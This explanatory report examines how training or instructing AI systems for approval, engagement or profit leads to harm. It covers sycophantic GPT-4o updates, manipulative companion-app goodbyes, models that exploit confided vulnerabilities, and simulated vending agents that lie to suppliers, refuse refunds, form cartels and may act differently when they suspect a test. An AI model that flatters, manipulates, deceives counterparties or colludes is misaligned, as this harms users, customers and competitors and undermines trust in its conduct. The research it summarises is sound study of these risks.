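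The version trained hardest on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the version trained without them, but this was an increase from only about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent, and its safety score also fell. It became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said "bye" in 2.8 per cent of replies, up from 0.7 per cent, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In some cases it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still typing.

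This confirms, with real people and a much larger model, that training on approval can produce behaviour nobody wanted. Han and colleagues did not compare vulnerable users with others, so their results do not confirm targeting. Two of their findings are still worrying. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where lonely users are probably common. The model that predicted hearts also sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people seldom reward a chatbot for saying no.

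*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a commercial chatbot, reports similar trouble with thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. A comparable problem led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. The chatbot's developers chose not to train directly on predicted approval and used it only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This reduces the pressure to optimise for approval but does not remove it.

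### Extensions to persuasion and selling

Several later experiments also used simulated audiences, but for different tasks. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), language models competed for simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the social media task, training the models to win over users raised engagement by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent, even though the models had been instructed to stay truthful.

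In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in old London criminal trials, rewarding them for how far they moved a simulated juror towards a conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could count invented claims. Against stubborn jurors, these rose from about one per trial to more than six. A model trained on stubborn jurors invented evidence in nearly every trial, while one trained on neutral jurors did so in 73 per cent of trials. The researchers trained a separate model for each kind of juror, so neither model had to learn whom to deceive.

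The closest test of targeting in recent models involves no training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, asked 15 models to advise customers on 540 everyday choices. They recorded which option each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other one. An airline assistant that had always recommended a $420 refund began to recommend a $150 voucher, citing the customer's shortage of money as the reason.

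To isolate targeting, the researchers compared customers who mentioned a difficulty with customers who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. They counted replies that used the customer's situation as a reason to take the promoted option, then subtracted the rates seen when the models had no secret instruction. In the nine open models, money trouble raised the rate by 10.4 percentage points and anxiety by 6.7. Twelve of the 15 models exploited at least one of these two difficulties. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol exploited neither, which suggests that developers can prevent this behavior.

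These results show that many current models can turn a weakness that a user has confided into a sales argument when a company gives them a goal, but not that training on user approval would lead the same models to do so unprompted.

Jiang and colleagues also did not measure whether customers would follow the advice. They cite an experiment by Sahand Sabour and others in which giving GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective raised people's odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports experiments with 10,101 people, found that how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Most of these simulations report counts of manipulative replies, which are therefore an uncertain measure of harm.

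### Better fixes

Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasiveness and honesty by combining three measures: a prompt listing acceptable ways to persuade, a few honest examples to imitate, and a penalty in the reward signal for dishonest tactics. Improving a model's ability to recognise invented claims did not reliably make it more honest. The penalty works best where a judge can check claims against a list of evidence, which therapy conversations lack.

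Better detectors might make filtering more useful. Jiang and colleagues trained small models to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk, and the best model was right 83 per cent of the time. General-purpose models given only an instruction, like the filter in the 2024 study, averaged at most 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data, and a chatbot could discover those vulnerabilities during its own training.

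Another approach, tested in *RLHS* (2025), shows evaluators a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, this served users' interests better than immediate ratings did, and satisfaction stayed high. The method suits the booking problem well, since a customer who sees that no ticket exists will not reward the lie. It would help less with a gambler who still approves after seeing the losses. For such users, a developer may need to penalise the chatbot's influence on them as well as correct the rating.

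## Commercial chatbots tuned on approval and return visits

In April 2025 OpenAI used customer ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The update flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters, had been selecting replies for engagement since at least 2023.

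### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May 2025 with more detail about training and testing.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

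In an invented example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 10% in the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63, but at 40% the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.64.

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style. Despite the testers' impressions, OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

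OpenAI finished releasing the model on Friday 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, which in effect adds a guardrail metric. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to favour long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users tire of, but less with bad advice that still pleases them after six months.

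The accounts are good evidence that relying on approval can distort a company's tests as well as its training. They are weaker evidence that the thumbs-up data caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

### Daily use as a measure of success

OpenAI wrote that it looks at "usage patterns" in its A/B tests but did not say which ones had favoured the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. Engineers had narrowed many versions of the update to a handful, and one called HH did best in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred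 its replies and were more likely to return daily.

OpenAI used return visits to help choose between finished models. None of this shows that the company also put them into the reward signal, but an objective can influence a product through model selection as well as through training.

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. It described GG as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

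A spokeswoman said that OpenAI aims for "healthy engagement" and pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That inference is reasonable for someone who returns every morning with a new spreadsheet problem, but less convincing for someone who returns for reassurance about a delusion, and a count of daily users does not distinguish between them.

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The memo shows managers setting an engagement target while the company was still trying to reduce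 emotional reliance, though it does not prove that anyone weakened a safeguard.

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

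The estimates depend heavily on the software that detects such conversations. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand, the false alarms alone would exceed the 0.07 per cent figure. It will also miss people who give no sign of their condition. The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many of those flagged would have been in crisis without it. Mental health professionals told The New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking.

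OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update produced 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of its standards, depending on the kind of conversation. Clinicians comparing the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult cases found a smaller improvement, of 39 to 52 per cent, and agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. This is a useful addition, but the company did not say how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

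### What the lawsuits allege

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. This count cannot show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis.

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that OpenAI relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide to keep users engaged. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says it directed him to help more than 100 times. A newspaper reported that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

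California courts have since combined similar cases into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), in which the company asks the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerge. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more claims on 16 October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), his family's complaint alleges that ChatGPT is designed to maximise engagement and that its safeguards are inadequate for developing minds.

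Another complaint is more about chatbots agreeing with users than about how long people use them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that Bowen Wan's parents allege GPT-4o helped her plan to stop taking her epilepsy medicine and praised her for refusing a blood test. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after she reportedly died.

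These claims remain unproven. Plaintiffs who say a chatbot was designed for engagement will need evidence of what OpenAI rewarded in training and which measures it used to decide on releases. The social-media verdicts of 2026 suggest juries will consider such arguments about design.

Character.AI, a companion app popular with teenagers, faced similar suits earlier. In one, a Florida mother blamed the app for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app's design had caused the deaths. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

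### Chai's reward for continued conversation

OpenAI says user ratings are one signal among many. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe a system optimized directly for engagement. Most of them worked for Chai Research, whose app then had millions of daily users.

The researchers collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. They labelled a reply 1 if the user went on talking and 0 if the conversation soon ended, and trained a small language model to predict the label. This let them select for engaging replies without retraining the chatbot. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the system sent the one the small model rated most likely to keep the conversation going.

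The researchers also tried a second sign of approval, which was whether users accepted a reply or disliked it and pressed a button to get another. The small model could learn to predict this choice. In a 30-day A/B test, the researchers compared three versions with the same chatbot without any selection.

| What the small model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at 30 days |
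|---|---|---|
| The user will continue talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative changes, with margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30 per cent rise means 13 would be.

The version that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back. The version that avoided replies users rejected raised retention twice as much, which suggests that a company can gain more from pleasing its users than from prolonging each session. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure loneliness, sleep or well-being, so their results don't show whether returning users were better off.

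Choosing from 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14 per cent. The researchers kept four because generating more replies cost more and took longer, and a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent. Cost and speed therefore limited how strongly the system was optimised for longer conversations. The researchers report no guardrail metric for users' welfare.

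The label for continued conversation is also flawed because it counts the last reply before a user leaves as a failure, whether the user was bored or had to cook dinner. A goodbye is almost always the last reply, so a model trained on this label learns to avoid friendly goodbyes.

### What companion apps say when users leave

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companions in six apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then send a scripted farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times in each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each response was emotionally manipulative.

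PolyBuzz gave manipulative responses to 59 per cent of the goodbyes, Talkie to 57 per cent, Replika to 31 per cent, Character.AI to 26.5 per cent and Chai to 13.5 per cent. These five apps averaged 37.4 per cent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none in 200 attempts, and including it would lower the average to 31 per cent.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative responses, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In others, the companion claimed it would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at a reason to stay, or described physically holding the user back. In a few, it ignored the goodbye. Some of these classifications are debatable, because a phrase like "You're leaving already?" may just be polite.

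The comparison between apps does not show that engagement training caused these responses, though it may encourage them. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, even though its researchers had published a method that penalised the end of a conversation, but its system may have changed by 2025. Companions may also have copied clinging lovers from the fiction in their training data or from characters that users wrote. Replika has said its app lets people log off easily and encourages breaks.

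To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six responses, after which participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two experiments, though the neutral goodbye was worded slightly differently in the second.

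| Response to the goodbye | Average extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
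| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative responses kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the promise to say one more thing, while anger made people write more after the other responses. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer. Three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, as they would with a person. In another experiment, the promise to say one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

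A company that tested these responses to see which kept users longest would choose the promise to say one more thing. If it also used users' intention to quit as a guardrail metric, it would reject the pleading and the grabbed arm but keep the promise, which made people no more likely to say they would leave the app. The risk of losing customers therefore deters a company only from manipulation that customers recognise.

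The extra time was small, at most about 80 seconds more than after a neutral goodbye. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a chatbot they didn't know. A lonely person who has confided in the same companion chatbot for a year might find it harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore its messages asking them to stay.

### Loneliness and dependence

Companion chatbots can also help. In earlier experiments, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People who spent 15 minutes a day with a companion for a week felt less lonely after their sessions. The effect depended largely on feeling heard. These results are short-term, but even brief relief matters to people who have nobody to call.

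OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But participants decided how long to talk each day, so loneliness may have caused heavy use instead of resulting from it.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano avoided this problem in a 2025 trial by randomly assigning people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. They found no significant difference between the two groups in social health or relationships. The trial involved fewer than 200 people, so it could have missed harm to a small minority.

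Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested dependence more directly in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025). In trials with 3,532 people, they randomly varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was. Over four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions became less enjoyable, but signs of attachment grew and people became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a moreish feed also separates wanting to continue from being glad to have done so. These trials are the best evidence that chatbots can increase the first without increasing the second.

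### Subscriptions and advertisements

How a company makes money affects what kind of use it wants. Suppose each message costs one cent to answer. A subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves the company $10 after that cost if they send 1,000 messages, but only $5 if they send 1,500. If a free user instead sees advertisements worth two cents a message, the same numbers of messages leave $10 and $15. A company that sells subscriptions therefore gains from keeping a customer from month to month, while one that sells advertising can also gain from every additional message.

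OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said that advertisements would not influence answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health, and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

The company can keep that last promise and still want people to return every day. A user who opens ChatGPT ten times for two minutes each time spends less time there than someone who has one half-hour conversation, but gives the company more evidence of a habit and more chances to show advertisements. Keeping advertisements out of the answers also does not stop a product team from seeking more conversations.

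Anthropic announced in the same month that its rival chatbot, Claude, would stay free of ads. It argued that ads would give it an incentive to increase how long people use Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic gives up less revenue by making this promise than OpenAI would, because most of its revenue comes from businesses and subscribers, and it used the promise in its marketing. Subscriptions also give a company a reason to make its chatbot hard to give up.

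Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, so a longer conversation can be worth money to the company even if no advertisement appears in it.

The business model alone does not determine how often a companion app uses manipulative goodbyes. When De Freitas and colleagues tested them, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, while Replika and Character.AI relied on paid extras. The apps with advertisements had both the highest rates of manipulative goodbyes and the lowest among these five.

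### Laws on companion chatbots

American states have so far regulated mainly what a companion must disclose and how it must respond to a crisis.

| Law | Main requirements | Limit on seeking engagement |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | A procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human | None |
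| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | A published procedure for suicidal users, disclosure that the companion is artificial, and protection of minors from sexual content | Known minors must get a reminder to take a break every three hours |
| Washington's HB 2225, signed in 2026 and applying from January 2027 | Disclosure, a procedure for suicidal users and extra protection for minors | Bans manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot |

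A reminder after three hours doesn't stop a companion chatbot from delaying a user's departure by 80 seconds every evening. An early draft of SB 243 would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that clause before the bill passed, but the final law lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

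A second California bill, AB 1064, came closest to restricting the objective itself. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably prioritize engagement over its safety rules, or agreement with a child over accuracy and safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought its broad restrictions might in effect ban minors from using chatbots. His concern was reasonable, since a company can seldom prove that a language model will never do something. A rule about the reward signals and launch targets a company uses would be easier to check, if regulators could see them.

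In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. The orders are part of a study, so they do not restrict what the companies may optimise.

Washington's law instead targets methods, including excessive praise meant to prolong use and displays of loneliness, guilt or distress when a minor tries to leave. It would cover "I exist solely for you". The promise to say one more thing kept people talking longest in the experiment, but it expresses no distress, so a court would have to decide whether the law's broader wording covers it. The ban protects only minors, so adults are left with just a reminder that the companion is not human.

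## AI agents told to maximise profit

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as email, a bank account or a price list, so it can carry out a task over many steps. A company can write an objective such as "maximise profit" in the agent's instructions without collecting ratings or retraining the model.

### Instructed and trained objectives

Training a chatbot on users' approval changes the numbers inside the model, so the objective stays with the model wherever a company uses it, and outsiders have to infer it from the model's behaviour or from training records. Telling an agent to maximise profit doesn't change those numbers. The instruction applies only while its text is in the model's input. A court can read that text, and the company using the agent can rewrite it in a minute.

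A model follows an instruction to make money because its developer trained it to follow instructions, and training also affects what it will refuse to do while pursuing profit. Researchers can separate the effects of the instruction and the training by giving different models the same instruction, or by giving one model several instructions.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could run a simple business for a long time without losing track of it. Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that went wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

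The current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. A model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers sometimes demand refunds. Andon Labs instructs the model to treat profit and its bank balance as the primary goal, and tells it that after a year it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance".

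Vending-Bench Arena puts vending machines run by different models at the same location. The models can email and trade with one another, but each is scored on its own balance.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported the following results. The balances are averages of six runs in which each model operated its machine alone, while the conduct was seen in both versions of the test.

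| Model | Final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
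| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but joined no cartels |

### Lies, refunds and cartels

Models often misremember prices. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its first supplier had refused to give it. The second supplier matched the invented price. On 3,000 cans, this would save $1,050, more than a tenth of the model's average final balance. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts.

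Refusing refunds also raises the score. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across six arena games. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had lied about paying refunds, according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. If a real shop did this, it would lose customers, and people would eventually complain to their banks. Andon Labs says that price, weather, season and day of the week influence simulated sales, but does not mention the machine's reputation. If reputation has no effect, the simulation rewards refusing a refund more than a real market would.

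Opus 4.6 also organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. When rivals were desperate for stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a considerable markup. Under the pricing rule, a rival with an empty machine and a delivery three days away is a captive user, since it will pay almost anything below its own selling price. Claude Fable 5 planned to make such dependence permanent by turning a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

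The clearest counts are for price-fixing. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by that much about one time in ten. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is more convincing, because Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. However, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 faced different opponents.

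Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for the GPT model in the same games and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Breaking a truce is a different kind of misconduct from not paying refunds, though reports list the two together. A model that agrees to fix prices and then undercuts its partners has deceived them, but its customers pay less than if it had kept its word.

### Why the best earner did not need to lie

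Since the models had the same basic task, much of the difference in their conduct probably comes from training. The results of training can vary from one model to the next, as they did with Anthropic's successive Claude models. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview deceived others and formed cartels. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and showed none of the other misconduct. Fable 5 bargained deceptively again, and Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels but still lied.

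In the newest results, GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did not lie, while Opus 5.5 lied and earned less than Opus 5. These results fit poorly with the subtitle of Andon Labs' post on Opus 4.8, "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", which suggests that honesty reduces profit. Andon Labs attributes high scores to working steadily throughout the year and getting good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers, so an honest model that does both well can earn more than a dishonest one that does not.

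Even so, an individual lie can increase profit. The supplier who matched a false quote gave Opus 5.5 a lower price, which raised the model's score. If a developer used the vending balance as a reward signal, training would reinforce such lies, and the model would be trained to pursue profit, not just instructed to.

### Models that suspect a test

Some of the models appear to have known that the business was not real. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* makes this claim about the models that competed with Opus 5. There is more detail about Claude Fable 5.2, which Andon Labs tested in November 2026. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report, the model recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that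 customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and came twelfth.

This makes the misconduct harder to interpret. Lying to a supplier the model believes to be fictional may be closer to bluffing at cards than to fraud. But a model may also behave better when it suspects a test than it would with real customers, because it expects someone to read its emails. The simulations cannot show which effect is larger.

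Trials with real money have so far mostly shown the agents to be incompetent. In December 2025 Anthropic and The Wall Street Journal let one Claude agent run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices while another acted as chief executive. The business started with $1,000 and, Futurism reported, was ruined by orders for a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* asks models to invent businesses and make a profit from them in the real world. One tally listed 15 businesses with 12 sales between them. All 15 had lost money, for a total loss of $2,742. Two of them, Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow, appear from their names to be aimed at people in a hurry, who are less likely to compare prices. Two names out of 15 are not enough to show that the models were looking for captive users, but a more capable agent with the same objective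 would have good reason to look for them.

### Moloch's Bargain

In Vending-Bench, the model is instructed to pursue profit. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou instructed models to stay truthful but trained them to win over simulated audiences, and the training worked against the instruction. The models were small, with about 8 billion parameters each, and wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories.

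For each task, one language model wrote competing versions, and a second, playing members of an audience, chose between them. One training method taught the first model to imitate the winning version. Another also taught it to predict what the audience would think of each version, which gives it more information than the choice alone.

| Task | Gain in the objective | Rise in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
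| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

An instruction to be honest therefore did not cancel the effect of an objective that rewarded winning. This matters for companies that write good rules for an agent but then choose or train it based on its sales.

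The size of the effect is less certain. The figures are relative increases, so a rise of 188.6 per cent could mean that disinformation went from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 to about 58. A language model also judged which texts were harmful, and its errors could depend on style. If training makes pitches more emphatic and the model labels emphatic text as deceitful, the measured increase in deceit will be too large. Populist rhetoric is also a poor measure of harm, since a candidate can attack elites without saying anything false.

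The simulated customers are the weakest part of the experiment. They cannot use the product, return it or warn their friends, so the seller faces no later consequences for a false claim. Sellers who meet each customer only once are in much the same position, and the results probably apply better to them than to a shop that depends on regulars.

### High prices without an agreement

The cartels in the vending games involved emails that a prosecutor could read. Pricing software can also arrive at high prices when its owners never communicate and, unlike RealPage's clients, never pool their data. Economists call this tacit collusion. US price-fixing law generally requires an agreement, so high prices that arise without one may be legal.

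Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns €1,500 on the first day, before its rival reacts. A price war then leaves each with €600 a day. Undercutting gains €500 at first but costs €400 for each day of the war, so it loses money overall if the war lasts two days or more. Each station can keep its price high merely because it expects the other to retaliate.

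Software can strengthen this expectation by reacting faster. If the rival's program matches a cut within an hour, the station that undercuts gains only about €21 before the price war starts, and a single day of low prices still costs it €400. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have analysed a related case without learning or punishment. When one firm commits to software that quickly follows a slower rival's price, the rival has little to gain from a cut, and both firms' prices can stay high.

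### Calvano's learning algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists tested whether simple programs could learn to retaliate by themselves. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of estimated long-run profit for each action in each situation. In their main experiment, each of two sellers chose from 15 prices based only on the last round's prices. Each table therefore covered 225 possible situations and had 3,375 entries.

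After each round, a program updated one entry:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit this round + d × best estimate for the next round)

Here, a is the speed of learning and d is the weight on future profit. The programs usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random, less often as time went on. Their reward was their own profit, and their code contained no reference to cooperation.

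Each unit cost 1 to supply. Two competing sellers who understood the market would have charged about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.92. The programs typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn above the competitive level.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both prices returned to roughly their starting levels over several more rounds. The temporary losses usually made the first cut unprofitable. This pattern is better evidence of collusion than high prices alone, which could also mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete.

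The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. If a shop changed its price every five minutes, half a million rounds would take nearly five years. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but persisted with four sellers.

Other economists ask how much depends on the program's design. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes let a program use each round to revise its estimates for all the prices it could have charged, not just the one it charged. Prices then fell close to the competitive level. A program that learns only from its own choices may try a price cut at a bad moment, record a poor result and seldom try again. *Institutional AI* (2026) also notes that stable high prices depend on when the sellers move and what they can observe.

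### Language models that set prices

A language model already has some knowledge of business, so it does not need years of practice in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. Each round, an agent saw recent prices and its own recent sales, read its own earlier notes and chose a new price. It could not message its rival, and its instructions did not suggest collusion.

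The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. They also tended to match the direction of a rival's price changes, which over several rounds punishes undercutting and rewards restraint. Their written plans often included the aim of avoiding price wars, and the researchers analysed that text and identified this concern as one cause of the high prices.

Small changes in the prompt substantially changed the prices agents set. Both main versions told the agent to maximise its user's long-run profit. One also told it not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the other that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but higher with the first. A manager could write either sentence without thinking about collusion, and a regulator would find nothing in it that looked like an order to fix prices. Because the model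 stayed the same, the difference in prices is direct evidence that an instruction's wording can change an agent's conduct. Comparisons between vending models cannot provide such evidence.

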